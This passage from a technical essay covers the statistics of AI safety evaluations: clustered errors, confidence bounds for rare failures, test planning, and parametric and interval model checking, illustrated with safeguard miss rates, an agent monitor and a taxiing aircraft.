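Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic models on three public benchmarks. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. It was 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in many languages, and 1.10 times as large on the reading test RACE-H. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent questions, the DROP result was about as precise as one from a ninth as many independent questions.

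The calculation is simpler when every task has the same number of runs, m, and results from the same task have a correlation of ρ. Each result then has m − 1 partners, and each partner adds ρ times the variance of a single result. The total variance is the ordinary variance multiplied by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

For 100 tasks run ten times each with a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 1,000 runs are therefore equivalent to 1,000/5.5, or about 182, independent trials. Running each task 100 times would raise this only to 198, and more repeats could never raise it above 200, so evaluators who want a tighter interval need more tasks.

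The reviewer's result would be weaker for the same reason if the 200 inputs were 20 inputs, each worded ten ways. If results for different wordings of the same input had a correlation of 0.5, the 200 would give about as much information as 36 independent inputs. Even with no misses, a test of 36 inputs only bounds the miss rate below 8%.

Repeats still help when ρ is low. Miller works through a case in which the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Asking each question twice reduces the variance by a third, and asking four times halves it, but no number of repeats reduces it by more than two thirds. In this case ρ, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between questions, is 1/3.

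A test with no failures gives no information about ρ, since all the results are the same, and both the clustered and ordinary standard errors are zero. The cautious solution is to count tasks instead of runs. Suppose 100 independent tasks are run ten times each without a failure. With 95% confidence, the chance that a new task produces at least one failure in ten runs is below 3.0%. The failure rate per run can't be higher than that chance, so it is below 3.0% too. An analyst who treated the 1,000 runs as independent would claim an upper bound of 0.3%.

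### Hierarchical models and official guidance

A hierarchical model accounts for repeated runs by giving each task its own failure rate and assuming these rates come from a common distribution. The analyst estimates the distribution and the overall rate together. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* simulates tests with clustered questions. A Bayesian model of this kind was the only method whose intervals contained the true value as often as stated at every test size. Normal intervals contained it less often than stated in small tests, even with clustered standard errors. The Bayesian model also did well when the true accuracies came from a different distribution than the one it assumed.

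Government institutes have begun to recommend such models. The UK's AI Security Institute developed HiBayES, a framework for data with several levels, such as repeated answers within questions and questions within subject areas. The institute warns that conventional analysis does not track uncertainty across these levels, which can lead evaluators to overestimate or underestimate a model's abilities.

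A February 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in the test (benchmark accuracy) from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions (generalized accuracy). Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because the test questions are a sample of that population. A safety claim about future requests depends on generalized accuracy, so an analyst who uses the interval for benchmark accuracy will understate the uncertainty.

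NIST fitted hierarchical models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. This gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simpler methods did, but required more assumptions about the data. The hierarchical models also separate variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. For example, a set of language models averaged about 83% on two tasks, one about reading tables and one about judging logical arguments. On the table task, the language models answered each question more consistently, but their performance varied more between questions, so repeated runs would add less information than on the logic task.

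General guidance on evaluation is less specific. In January 2026 NIST released a draft for comment, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to the trade publication Executive Gov, the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against generalising a score too far. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It advises evaluators to run several trials per item and to report standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals, but doesn't explain when each is suitable. It also doesn't cover tests of safeguards or of how often a model misbehaves, where failures are rare and the choice of interval matters most.

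### Confidence in several rates at once

A system-level claim usually depends on more than one error rate, and the confidence that all the bounds hold is lower than the confidence in each one. If two bounds each have a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong may be as high as 10%. To keep this overall chance to at most α across r rates, the Bonferroni correction allows each bound at most an α/r chance of being wrong. The correction doesn't assume independence because, as with separate pathways to harm, the overall chance is never more than the sum of the individual chances.

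If the filter and the reviewer each get a one-sided 97.5% upper bound, we can be 95% confident that both bounds hold. These bounds are the upper ends of the two-sided 95% intervals in the table, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the filter's miss rate is below 0.87% and the reviewer's is below 3.6%. *agent-risk* (2026), which deals with changes to AI agents, uses the same correction for two quantities estimated from a log. It computes a Clopper–Pearson upper limit for each at half the error level, so the chance that either limit is wrong is at most the full error level.

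The Bonferroni correction raises exact bounds on rare failures only moderately. With ten rates and 300 trials without a failure for each, every bound has to hold at 99.5% confidence instead of 95%, which raises it from 0.99% to 1.75%. If the tests are independent, the Šidák correction is slightly less strict, but for two rates it only raises the error probability allowed for each from 2.5% to 2.53%. Arawjo notes that Bonferroni can be much too strict when an evaluator compares many models or prompts on the same items, because the comparisons then depend strongly on one another.

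### Choosing the number of trials

The easiest way to plan a test is to start from the bound the claim needs. Srivastava requires assessors to fix the highest tolerable rate before testing, and counts a claim as supported only if the upper bound is at or below that rate. The zero-failure formula then gives the minimum number of trials.

A test plan that allows no failures is risky for the developer, since a good system can fail once by chance. Allowing a few failures requires a longer test but makes a good system more likely to pass. Passing any plan in the table shows with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%.

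| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% | 46% |
| 10 | 1,693 | over 99.9% | 77% |

A system with a true rate of 0.5% meets the requirement, yet it would fail the shortest test more than three times out of four. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests AI systems trained by trial and error, also finds that the number of trials needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit. With no failures, about 45 trials are enough to show at 90% confidence that a rate is below 5%. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) tabulates the upper bound for a fixed number of trials. At 90% confidence, 300 trials give a bound of 0.8% with no failures, 3.1% with five and 8.9% with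 twenty.

The company can plan a longer test of the reviewer in the same way. To lower the upper end of the reviewer's interval from 3.6% to 2%, it would need about 800 hazardous inputs in total, assuming the reviewer still misses 1% of them.

Testers have to choose the plan before they see any results. Suppose they begin with 299 trials and no allowed failures, and whenever they see too many failures, they extend the test, first to 473 trials with one allowed failure, then to 628 with two, and then to 773 with three. A system with a true failure rate of exactly 1% should pass at most 5% of the time, but under this procedure it passes about 11%. *CORE-RL* suggests adding trials only while early results leave certification feasible, which would weaken the guarantee in the same way unless the tester corrected for it. A simple option is a Bonferroni correction for the four looks at the data,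 which would require 437 failure-free trials at the first look instead of 299.

Bayesian methods allow more freedom about when to stop sampling. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends adding samples until the credible interval reaches a preset width, and *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes software that does this automatically for each test item and group of tasks. The credible interval keeps its meaning under this rule because the updated distribution depends only on the prior and the data. But the rule doesn't guarantee that, over many tests, 95% of the intervals will contain the true rate, so the result gives no assurance to an assessor who doesn't accept the prior.

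## Carrying the intervals through the formula: parametric model checking

The company now has an exact 95% interval for each miss rate. The point estimates give a 26% chance of at least one joint miss in a year, and the next step is to work out how uncertain that figure is, given the two intervals.

### Inserting the ends of the intervals

The calculation is easy when the result moves in only one direction as each rate rises. *Fast Parametric Model Checking through Model Fragmentation* (Fang, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from currency trading, in which a program asks one web service for exchange rates and turns to another only if the first is busy. If the services answer with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the program gets its data with probability p₁ + (1 − p₁)p₂. This rises with both p₁ and p₂, so its lowest value comes from the lower ends of their intervals and its highest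 from the upper ends. If tests put each probability between 0.8 and 0.9 with 95% confidence, the program succeeds with a probability between 0.96 and 0.99. The confidence in this range is about 90%, because both intervals have to contain the true probabilities.

The same method works for the filter and the reviewer, as long as their misses are independent. Both rates push the yearly chance up.

| Values used | Filter | Reviewer | Joint miss rate | Chance of a miss in the year |
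|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower ends | 0.06% | 0.12% | 0.00008% | 0.7% |
| Point estimates | 0.3% | 1% | 0.003% | 26% |
| Upper ends | 0.87% | 3.6% | 0.031% | 96% |

The Bonferroni correction gives 95% confidence that both upper ends hold, so the company can say with the same confidence that the yearly chance is below 96%. The full range, from 0.7% to 96%, holds with at least 90% confidence.

The range is this wide because the uncertainties in the two miss rates multiply. The upper bound on the filter's miss rate is about three times its point estimate and the reviewer's is about three and a half times, so the joint rate could be about ten times its estimate. Larger tests would narrow the range slowly. If both tests were ten times as large and found misses at the same rates, the upper bound on the yearly chance would still be 48%.

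Inserting only the ends of a rate's interval into the formula can give the wrong range if the result rises with the rate over part of the interval and falls over another part. For example, the chance that an agent fails a task on its first attempt and completes it on its second is p(1 − p), where p is its success rate on each attempt. If p lies between 0.3 and 0.6, the results at the ends are 0.21 and 0.24, but the highest result is 0.25, at p = 0.5. For formulas like this, the analyst has to search the whole region of possible rates for the lowest and highest results.

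### Sampling the rates

Monte Carlo sampling replaces the search with random draws. The analyst draws a value for each rate from its updated (posterior) distribution, puts the values into the formula, and repeats this many thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is a credible interval for the system-level claim. This works for any formula, including one that exists only as a computer program.

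With uniform priors, the company would draw the filter's rate from Beta(4, 998) and the reviewer's from Beta(3, 199). The middle 95% of the yearly chances then runs from about 7% to 84%, with a median of 37%. The median is above the point estimate of 26% because a uniform prior gives some weight to high rates, which matters when a test has found only two or three misses.

The sampled range is narrower than the one from the interval ends because the two rates are seldom extreme together in a draw, whereas the interval ends allow for the worst value of both at once. Both rates exceed their 97.5% points in only about one draw in 1,600, and fewer than one draw in 400 gives a yearly chance above 96%.

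Both ranges are valid, but they support different statements. The upper bound of 96% needs no prior. The 84% figure is what someone should believe if they have uniform priors and treat the two rates as independent. But learning that the filter is worse than expected might reasonably raise their estimate of the reviewer's error rate too, for instance if the same team built both on the same data. Drawing the rates separately leaves out this connection and makes the range too narrow. The wider range is easier to defend in a safety case that others will contest.

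A common mistake in sampling is to draw separate values for the same unknown rate when it appears twice in the formula. If the company replaced the filter with a second copy of the reviewer, both copies would have the same miss rate, so each round should use one draw for both. Separate draws would understate the average joint miss rate by about a quarter, even if the copies missed inputs independently.

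### Clean component tests without independence

All these ranges depend on the assumption that the filter and the reviewer miss inputs independently. Without it, the joint miss rate can be as high as the filter's own, which has a one-sided upper bound of 0.77%, or 77 misses a year.

Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, show how to combine tests of several components without assuming independence, provided that no test fails. The problem arose in nuclear power, where engineers running statistical tests on the protection systems of two British plants, Sizewell B and Hinkley Point C, had the hardware for only one component.

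If a system fails only when both of its components fail, the worst case is that they fail on exactly the same inputs, a share q of all inputs. Each test of either component has a chance q of revealing the problem. The chance that n₁ tests of one component and n₂ tests of the other all succeed is (1 − q)^(n₁ + n₂), the same as for n₁ + n₂ tests of the whole system. If they all succeed, q is below 3/(n₁ + n₂) with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. Additional failures of only one component would make clean tests less likely without making the system more dangerous, so no other pattern of failures gives a higher bound.

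For larger systems, Bishop and Povyakalo use minimal cutsets. A cutset is a set of components whose joint failure brings down the system, and it is minimal if no smaller set within it would do so. The analyst adds up the clean tests for the components in each minimal cutset and takes the smallest total, N_min. The upper bound on the system's probability of failure is

ln(1/α)/N_min

The table applies this to 3,000 clean tests in total, at 95% confidence.

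| The system fails if | Tests per component | N_min | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| both of two components fail | any split | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| either of two components fails | 1,500 and 1,500 | 1,500 | 0.20% |
| any two of three components fail | 1,000 each | 2,000 | 0.15% |
| any two of three components fail | 100, 100 and 2,800 | 200 | 1.5% |
| the first fails, or the second and third both fail | 1,000 each | 1,000 | 0.30% |
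| the first fails, or the second and third both fail | 1,500, 750 and 750 | 1,500 | 0.20% |

How the tests are split can therefore matter as much as how many there are. In a later paper, *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2022) use linear programming to find the best split for any system structure.

Suppose the filter and the reviewer had passed their 1,000 and 200 trials without a miss. The bound on the joint miss rate would be 3/1,200, or 0.25%, compared with 0.30% from the filter's test alone. The reviewer's test lowers the worst case only in proportion to the number of trials. If the company could assume independence, the same clean tests would give a bound of 0.007%, which is 37 times lower. A company that doesn't know whether the safeguards fail together has to accept the higher bound, but its testers can use random hazardous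 inputs for both tests and don't have to collect thousands of inputs to find the few that the filter misses.

Oddly, when the failure of any two of three programs can bring down the system, the method gives a higher bound for three different programs (0.15%) than for three identical copies (0.10%). Identical copies always fail together, so testing one gives evidence about all of them, whereas two different programs might share a fault that the third lacks. Bishop and Povyakalo acknowledge that engineers normally expect diversity to improve reliability. Their bound does not include this expected benefit, because that would require evidence about how often different programs fail on different inputs.

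### Turning a chain into a formula

The examples so far have formulas short enough to write down directly. An AI agent that works in a loop can reach a failure after any number of steps, so its formula has to add up the probabilities of infinitely many routes. Parametric model checking does this by removing states from the Markov chain one at a time until only the start and the possible endings remain.

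Suppose that at each step an agent makes a serious error with probability a and finishes its task with probability e. Otherwise it goes on to the next step. A monitor catches an error with probability d and stops the run safely. If the monitor misses the error, the run fails.

The agent stays in the "working" state with probability 1 − a − e. It can make its first error at the first step, with probability a, or at the second, with probability (1 − a − e)a, and so on. These probabilities form a geometric series:

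a + (1 − a − e)a + (1 − a − e)²a + … = a/(a + e)

The loop has gone, and one arrow now leads from "working" to "error" with probability a/(a + e). The next step removes the "error" state by multiplying this by the chance that the monitor misses the error:

probability that a run fails = a(1 − d)/(a + e)

In general, to remove a state s, the analyst finds every pair of states i and j where the chain can go from i to s and from s to j, and adds P(i,s)P(s,j)/(1 − P(s,s)) to the probability of going directly from i to j. Dividing by 1 − P(s,s) accounts for the chain looping at s any number of times before it leaves. Solving a set of equations gives the same answer. If F is the probability that a working agent eventually fails, then F = (1 − a − e)F + a(1 − d), and rearranging gives the formula above.

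The formula depends on what happens after the monitor catches an error. If the monitor sends the agent back to work instead of stopping the run, the failure probability becomes a(1 − d)/(a(1 − d) + e). This is higher than when the run stops, because the agent can make further errors.

Suppose developers log 1,000 test runs with 20,000 steps in total. Fifty runs stop at an error and the other 950 finish without one. In a separate test, the developers plant 200 errors and the monitor misses 10. The point estimates are a = 0.25%, e = 4.75% and 1 − d = 5%, so the failure probability is 0.25% per run.

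This probability rises with a and falls with e and d. Splitting the 5% allowance for error three ways and inserting the worst end of each interval gives an upper bound of 0.66%. But a and e enter the formula only through a/(a + e), which is the share of runs that meet an error. The developers observed that share directly (50 of 1,000 runs), so they need only two intervals. The exact interval is 3.7% to 6.5% for the share and 2.4% to 9.0% for the monitor's miss rate. Multiplying the two lower ends together, and then the two upper ends, gives a failure probability between 0.09% and 0.59%. From the formula, developers can see which quantities the tests have to measure, and choosing those quantities better narrows the range without new data.

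The formula also shows where more testing would help most. If the developers planted another 200 errors and the monitor missed them at the same rate, the upper bound would fall from 0.59% to 0.50%. Another 1,000 full runs would lower it only to 0.54%. *Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction* (Alasmari, Calinescu and colleagues, 2021) presents VERACITY, a program that automates such choices. It tests components in rounds, choosing them by factors that include how strongly they affect the result and how much time or money their tests take. It is meant for cases in which the first interval is too wide to settle the claim, such as an interval from 76% to 98% when a server must handle at least 92% of requests.

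### Formal verification with confidence intervals

Researchers have combined these steps in a program called FACT. Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification with Confidence Intervals to Establish Quality of Service Properties*, set out the theory behind it. The analyst supplies a Markov chain with letters in place of the unknown probabilities, the event of interest, a confidence level, and counts of how often the system made each transition. The program then works in three stages:

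1. It derives an algebraic expression for the probability of the event.
2. It computes simultaneous intervals for the transitions out of each state, which means intervals that are all correct together with a stated confidence.
3. It searches for the lowest and highest values of the expression that these intervals allow, with the probabilities out of each state adding up to 1.

In a Markov chain, the choice in one state is independent of the choices in others, so the confidence levels multiply. For 95% confidence overall with two uncertain states, each state needs intervals at about the 97.5% level (the square root of 0.95). This is almost the same as a Bonferroni correction.

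Their main example is a web application. Of 5,884 requests, 3,174 went to a cache server, which answered 187 of them itself. The application was required to answer at least 2% of all requests this way. The point estimate is 187/5,884, or 3.2%. Calinescu and colleagues report a 95% range of 1.95% to 4.61%, which includes 2% and so doesn't settle whether the application met the requirement. The program then narrowed the range by giving one state a higher confidence level and the other a lower one. After 85 rounds, the range was 2.08% to 4.49%, and they concluded that the application met the requirement.

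That conclusion is right, but the search is a poor reason for it. The proof that the range holds with 95% confidence applies only if the analyst fixes the division of the confidence levels in advance. Choosing the division that gives the narrowest range for the observed counts can lower the true confidence, much as extending a test after seeing its results does. The search is also unnecessary. The two intervals in the example are more than twice as wide as the paper's printed formula gives, apparently because the calculation used z² where the formula has z. With the printed formula, the range is 2.6% to 3.8%, well clear of the limit. The error makes the range too wide, so it could lead an assessor to reject a good system but not to accept a bad one.

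*FACT* (Calinescu, Johnson and Paterson, 2016) presents the program. The search is off by default because it is slow, and *FACT* recommends turning it on when the required limit falls inside the range. But that is when a range chosen after seeing the counts is most likely to change the verdict. An assessor who wants a firm 95% should fix the confidence levels before looking at the counts, or collect more data.

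Calinescu and colleagues also simulated the web application with known probabilities to compare the ranges with the true values. With 10,000 observations from each uncertain state, they could show with 94% confidence, but not 95%, that at least 65% of requests avoided the database and the file server. For a reliability requirement of 99.5%, which was less than half a percentage point from the true value, they needed 100,000 observations from each state to reach 99% confidence.

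### An aircraft that steers by camera

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, applied parametric model checking to a real neural network. Boeing had built an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle of its heading from each camera image. A controller then steers left, right or straight ahead. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

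Nobody can write down a useful formula for a 24-layer network and every image it might see. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore replaced the camera and the network with a table of error rates. They divided the aircraft's position into five classes and its heading into three, ran the network on 11,108 labelled images, and counted how often it mistook each class for another. Such a table of counts is a confusion matrix. Dividing each count by the total for its row gives the transition probabilities for the Markov chain. These are the figures for heading:

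| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (7,035 images) | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left (2,101 images) | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right (1,972 images) | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The main danger is in the bottom row. If the aircraft is turned to the right and the network classifies it as turned to the left, the controller may steer it further right, past the 35-degree limit.

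They also modelled a run-time guard, a check that rejects images the network is likely to misread. Using a separate set of 5,554 images, they looked for patterns of network activity associated with large errors. When an image produces one of these patterns, the system discards it and takes another, and it stops taking images after ten rejections in a row. The guard accepted 9,125 of the 11,108 images (82.1%). The network classified heading correctly for 76% of the accepted images, compared with 70% of all images. For position, the figures were 66% and 62%.

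The study reports that the guard lowers the failure probabilities and narrows their intervals. Based on the published transition probabilities, it roughly halves the risk over a horizon of four steps, in which the aircraft starts on the centre line and moves three times. The chance of leaving the taxiway falls from 0.9% to 0.4%, and the chance of turning too far falls from 1.7% to 0.8%.

In the model, the guard also almost never gives up, but this result is less reliable. If 17.9% of images fail the check and each image is independent of the last, the probability of ten failures in a row is about 3 in 100 million. But images taken moments apart share the same light, weather and lens, so an aircraft facing a low sun could easily fail ten checks in a row. The same objection applies to the network's misreadings, which the chain also treats as independent from one step to the next. Păsăreanu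 and colleagues state that their analysis requires representative images and conditions that don't change.

Computing intervals was much harder than computing point estimates. With fixed probabilities, the standard model checker PRISM analysed 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second. FACT, which used the counts instead, could not get beyond four steps within a two-hour limit. Three movements of an aircraft are a small part of a journey to the runway, so the study's intervals cover too short a horizon to support a claim about real use.

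To get even that far, they left out every transition they never observed. Strictly, the chain should include each of these with its own interval, because by the rule of three, a transition seen 0 times in 2,101 images could still have a probability of up to 0.14%. The only property they could compute both ways covered three steps, and it took 141 seconds with the unobserved transitions and 6 seconds without them. The intervals were nearly the same, so they used the smaller model.

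Leaving out a transition sets its probability to exactly zero, which can make the upper bound too low. For example, the network never read a left heading as right, the mistake that would make the controller steer an aircraft already turned left even further left. The model with the guard therefore gives an aircraft that has just turned left from the centre line no chance of exceeding the limit at its next movement. The omission does little harm here because errors on the right-hand side are common and dominate the total. But in a typical safety claim, testers have never seen the dangerous transition, and a model without it would give a failure probability of zero with complete confidence, however few trials they had run.

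Two further problems affect the published intervals. The input for the system without the guard swaps two counts, 604 and 40, which places most of the network's errors at the centre line on the wrong side and makes the comparison with the guarded system inexact. Also, the intervals for the chance of giving up, which was around one in a million, did not widen steadily as the confidence level rose. Păsăreanu and colleagues suspect that the optimisation software could not handle such small numbers. Claims about rare harms often involve numbers of this size, so an analyst should check such results by another method.

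### When the formula is too large

Computing the formula can take too long even for a small chain. The first general method, by Daws, converted the chain into an expression whose length could grow faster than any polynomial in the number of states. Later programs remove states in a better order and simplify as they go. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) lists four tools that can analyse chains with unknown probabilities, including PRISM and Storm. When Fang and colleagues gave PRISM and Storm a model of a trading system with only 29 states and 58 transitions, neither produced a formula within an hour. The difficulty came from the number of unknown probabilities and the loops between states. To avoid it, Fang and colleagues cut the chain into fragments, find a formula for each, and link the results in a set of equations.

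Another approach replaces the exact formula with an approximation. In *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models*, Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026) choose random values for the unknown probabilities, compute the result for each choice with an ordinary model checker, and fit a simple polynomial to the results. The fit comes with a margin λ and a guarantee, such as 95% confidence that the polynomial is within λ of the true value for at least 95% of the possible settings. With two unknown probabilities and a linear polynomial, about 280 random settings are enough for this guarantee.

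One of Chi and colleagues' examples is a cloud service that recovers from faults. It admits a request with probability p, and a local repair succeeds with probability q. After a fault, the service either tries the repair or moves the request to another machine, whichever is more likely to succeed. The exact formula for the repair option is pq/(1 − p² + p²q). For the better of the two options, their approximation is −0.323 + 0.912p + 0.352q, with a margin of 0.082.

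As Chi and colleagues acknowledge, their guarantee leaves out up to 5% of the settings, and these may include the worst cases. Suppose p can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9 and q anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, as in the example. At p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, the true probability of recovery is 66%, but the approximation gives 57%, which is outside the margin. At p = 0.2 and q = 0.2, the true value is 4%, but the approximation gives −7%, which is also outside the margin and impossible for a probability. Both errors occur at corners of the region, where each probability is at the end of its range. Worst cases tend to lie at corners too, so the approximation is least reliable at the settings that usually determine a safety bound. An analyst can still use the polynomial to find the likely worst case quickly, and then compute the exact value there.

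They also search for the highest and lowest results with the DIRECT algorithm, which repeatedly divides the region into smaller boxes and concentrates on the promising ones. Of 2,997 test problems, DIRECT solved fewer than their earlier optimiser, but where both succeeded, it was usually faster and often found a slightly better value. How close it comes to the true optimum depends on how fast the result can change between neighbouring settings, which an analyst rarely knows.

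### Learning hidden rates from the whole system

All these methods need counts for individual transitions, but sometimes records exist only for the system as a whole. *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters* (Gerasimou and Zhao, 2026) presents EPIK, a method that starts from what experts know about observable results, such as how often a task succeeds and how long it takes. EPIK searches for distributions of the hidden transition probabilities that would reproduce those results, then puts these distributions into a formula for something that is rare, costly or risky to observe.

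Their example is a fruit-picking robot. It moves into position with success probability p, and each attempt to pick the fruit then fails with probability f. After a failed pick, it starts again with probability r and otherwise gives up. Removing the loop gives the probability of success:

p(1 − f)/(1 − pfr)

Suppose the experts know from 200 earlier missions that the robot succeeds 80% of the time and takes 4.75 seconds on average, but nobody recorded its energy use. EPIK searches for distributions of p, f and r that fit both facts, then uses them to predict energy use.

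A few facts about the whole system can't determine every hidden rate. If p is 0.9 and the robot never retries, a success rate of 80% implies that 11% of picks fail. If it retries half the time, the same success rate implies that 19% fail. Adding the mission time rules out some combinations but may leave many others, and these can give different values for the quantity the analyst wants to predict. Gerasimou and Zhao intend the resulting distributions as priors to be updated on test data. An analyst who has no such data and wants an upper bound on a harm would have to consider all the combinations that fit the records and take the worst.

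## Carrying ranges through a model state by state: interval model checking

Parametric model checking needs a formula, and some systems don't yield a usable one. The formula may take too long to compute, or the model may include choices that have no probability, such as an attacker's next move. Interval model checking instead carries the range on each arrow of the Markov chain through the model one state at a time, without needing a formula.

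### Interval Markov chains and decision processes

An interval Markov chain gives every pair of states i and j a lower limit l(i,j) and an upper limit u(i,j) on the probability of moving from i to j. It represents every ordinary chain whose probabilities satisfy

l(i,j) ≤ P(i,j) ≤ u(i,j)

and add up to 1 out of each state.

An interval Markov decision process lets each state offer one or more actions, each with its own set of ranges. The chooser may be a controller, such as an operator who decides whether to stop an AI agent after an alarm, or the environment, such as an attacker who decides which tool to target.

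The ranges can be read in two ways. In the once-and-for-all reading, each transition has one fixed probability that nobody knows exactly. This fits a filter whose miss rate is constant but was measured imprecisely. In the at-every-step reading, the probability may vary within the range each time the system visits the state. This fits a filter whose miss rate depends on something the model leaves out, such as the language of the request.

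*Reachability in Parametric Interval Markov Chains using Constraints* (Bart, Delahaye and colleagues, 2017) proves that the lowest and highest probabilities of ever reaching a given state are the same under both readings, even though the at-every-step reading allows more behaviour. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar result for decision processes. Without a deadline, the chance of eventually reaching the target from a state doesn't depend on when that state is visited, so the worst probabilities at one visit are also the worst at the next. A bound computed for a fixed rate therefore also holds if the rate drifts within its range.

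The readings can give different bounds when there is a deadline, because the worst probabilities may depend on how many steps remain. Suppose an attacker has three steps. At each step spent searching, the attacker finds nothing with probability 50%. Otherwise the attacker finds either a quick exploit, which works half the time at the next step, or a slow one, which always works but takes two more steps. The probability of finding each kind can be anywhere from 0 to 50%. If the probabilities are fixed, the worst case is that the attacker only ever finds slow exploits, and the attack succeeds 50% of the time. If they can change between steps, the worst case is that the attacker can find only slow exploits at the first step and only quick ones at the second, which raises the success rate to 62.5%. This is still a valid upper bound for a system with fixed probabilities, but it is higher than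 necessary.

### Robust value iteration

The standard algorithm imagines an opponent who sets the probabilities within their ranges to make harm as likely as possible. Every state has a value, which starts at 1 for the harmful state and 0 for all others. In each round, the algorithm updates the value of every other state as follows:

1. Give each successor (each state that could come next) the lower limit of its range.
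2. Subtract the total from 1 to find how much probability is left to place.
3. Sort the successors by their current values, highest first.
4. Raise the first successor to its upper limit, then the second, and so on, until no probability is left.
5. Multiply each successor's probability by its value and add up the products. The sum is the state's new value.

After k rounds, a state's value is the highest probability of reaching harm from there within k steps, under the at-every-step reading. Sorting the successors in the opposite order gives the lowest probability.

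In a decision process, the algorithm carries out these steps for every action. If an attacker makes the choice, it keeps the highest result. If a controller does, it keeps the lowest:

V(s) = min over actions a of [max over allowed P of Σ P(s,a,s′)V(s′)]

Keeping the lowest result assumes the controller will follow the policy that the calculation finds. To assess an existing controller, the analyst should instead fix the actions in the model to the ones that controller takes.

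*Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking of Systems with Ranged Probabilities*, by Ghorbal, Duggirala and colleagues, uses a chain small enough to work through by hand. Its states are a start, a relay, a target and a dead end.

| From | To start | To relay | To target | To dead end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.39–0.41 | 0.09–0.11 | 0.49–0.51 |
| Relay | 0.49–0.51 | 0 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.29–0.31 |

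In the first round, the lower limits on the transition probabilities out of the start add up to 0.97, which leaves 0.03 to assign. Only the target has a value above zero, so it gets 0.02, which brings it to its upper limit of 0.11. The remaining 0.01 can go to either of the other states. The start's value becomes 0.11. The same steps give the relay a value of 0.21.

In the second round, the target again rises to 0.11. The remaining 0.01 now goes to the relay, which has the second-highest value, raising its probability to 0.40. The start's value is 0.11 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.21 = 0.194. Sorting the states in the opposite order gives 0.09 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.19 = 0.166. The probability of reaching the target within two steps is therefore between 16.6% and 19.4%.

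Simply multiplying and adding the ends of the ranges would give 16.4% to 19.6%. The higher figure requires probabilities of 0.11 for the target and 0.41 for the relay, which would leave only 0.48 for the dead end, less than its lower limit. The extra width is small after two steps, but it builds up over more steps. In a 21-state model of an electricity grid over seven days, Ghorbal and colleagues found that plain interval arithmetic put one probability between 35% and 100%. Their method, which tracks how the errors are related, put it between 70% and 80%.

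Two rounds are enough for a claim about two steps. For the probability of ever reaching the target, the rounds have to continue until the values settle, here at a lower bound of 20.75% and an upper bound of 24.25%. The values climb from zero, so an analyst who stops early will understate the risk. After two rounds, the upper bound is only 19.4%, which is below even the final lower bound. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) addresses this by computing a second set of values that starts at 1 and comes down. After two rounds, the second set has reached 39.4%, which is far enough from 19.4% that the analyst knows to continue.

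### When one unknown rate appears in several places

The opponent sets the probabilities at each state separately, which keeps the calculation fast. In a real system, one unknown rate often determines the probabilities at several states, and ignoring this can make the resulting range much too wide.

The earlier example of an agent that fails once and then succeeds shows how much the range can widen. If the success rate p is the same on both attempts and lies between 0.3 and 0.6, the true range for p(1 − p) is 0.21 to 0.25. In an interval chain, the two attempts are different states with separate ranges, so the opponent can set the success rate to 0.3 on the first attempt and 0.6 on the second, which gives 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Reversing the rates gives 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The computed range is 0.12 to 0.42, more than seven times as wide as the true one.

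This error is always conservative, because separate ranges allow everything that a shared rate allows. Whether it matters depends on the requirement. In an example from the survey *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (2022), a rate between 0.4 and 0.7 governs two states. Lowering the rate makes the target easier to reach from one state but harder from the other. Separate ranges give a maximum probability of 78%, but the true maximum with a shared rate is 63%. The 78% bound is enough to show that the probability is at most 80%. If the limit were 70%, an assessor relying on that bound would reject a system that meets the requirement.

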